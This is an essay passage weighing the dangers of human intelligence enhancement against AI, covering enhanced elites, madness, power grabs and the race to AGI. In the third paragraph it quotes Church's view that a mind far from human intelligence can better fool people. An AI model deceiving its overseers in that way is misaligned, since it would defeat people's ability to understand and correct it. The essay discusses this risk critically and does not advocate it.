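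### Dangers of enhanced people

Vinge had hoped that amplification would be a safer path than AI, but concluded that it might not be. He wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder, because millions of years of evolution have left people inclined to treat competition as deadly.

Anissimov raised more detailed objections. He told Gizmodo that the brain is so finely tuned that most ways of disturbing it produce some kind of madness. Because madness feels like perfect sanity from the inside, an enhanced person who had gone mad would be hard to convince of it. He also said that someone far cleverer than everyone else might feel so alone that they lost all empathy, and that a sane but selfish leader could use enhancement to make himself impossible to remove.

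Anissimov thought AI could be safer because its makers, if they programmed it properly, could give it only selfless goals from the start. But programming it properly is the alignment problem, so he was comparing flawed people with a machine whose main danger he had assumed away. Church saw a risk in both AI and exceptional people. He told the Future of Life Institute that the further a mind is from ordinary human intelligence, the better it can fool us. He applied this to people too, since even twenty years of ethics education can't guarantee that a sociopath thinks about right and wrong as others do.

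Yudkowsky and Soares reply that modestly enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, unlike AI. They accept that a power grab is a reasonable fear, and propose starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in an institution with good incentives. Slow enhancement would help with Anissimov's worry about madness, since colleagues could notice changes and stop the process. Visible altruism is a weaker safeguard, because ambitious people can fake it to get a place on the team. Even "modest" enhancement means going one or two steps beyond Einstein, and nobody has any experience of how such people behave.

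Tsvibt answers the fear of an elite differently, arguing that if only a few people have access to enhancement, they may abuse it, but if it is widely available, the majority also becomes better at restraining the few. High prices could prevent wide access. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect was offering to test 100 embryos for up to $50,000, on top of the cost of fertility treatment. Wide access also conflicts with the "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which sounds much like Vinge's elite. The team's members might not cooperate either, since a child whose parents chose her embryo so that she could work on alignment may prefer a different career.

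Wide access brings a different danger, because some of the enhanced people would work on building AGI. Tsvibt accepts this, but replies that a society directing its cleverest people towards something so harmful has a problem that itself needs more brainpower. But the new AI researchers might build AGI before anyone had fixed that problem. Tsvibt also expects sufficiently clever researchers to see the danger and stop, though seeing it may not be enough. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that AI poses a risk of extinction, and their companies kept building it. Making them cleverer wouldn't change that if each expects a rival to continue regardless.
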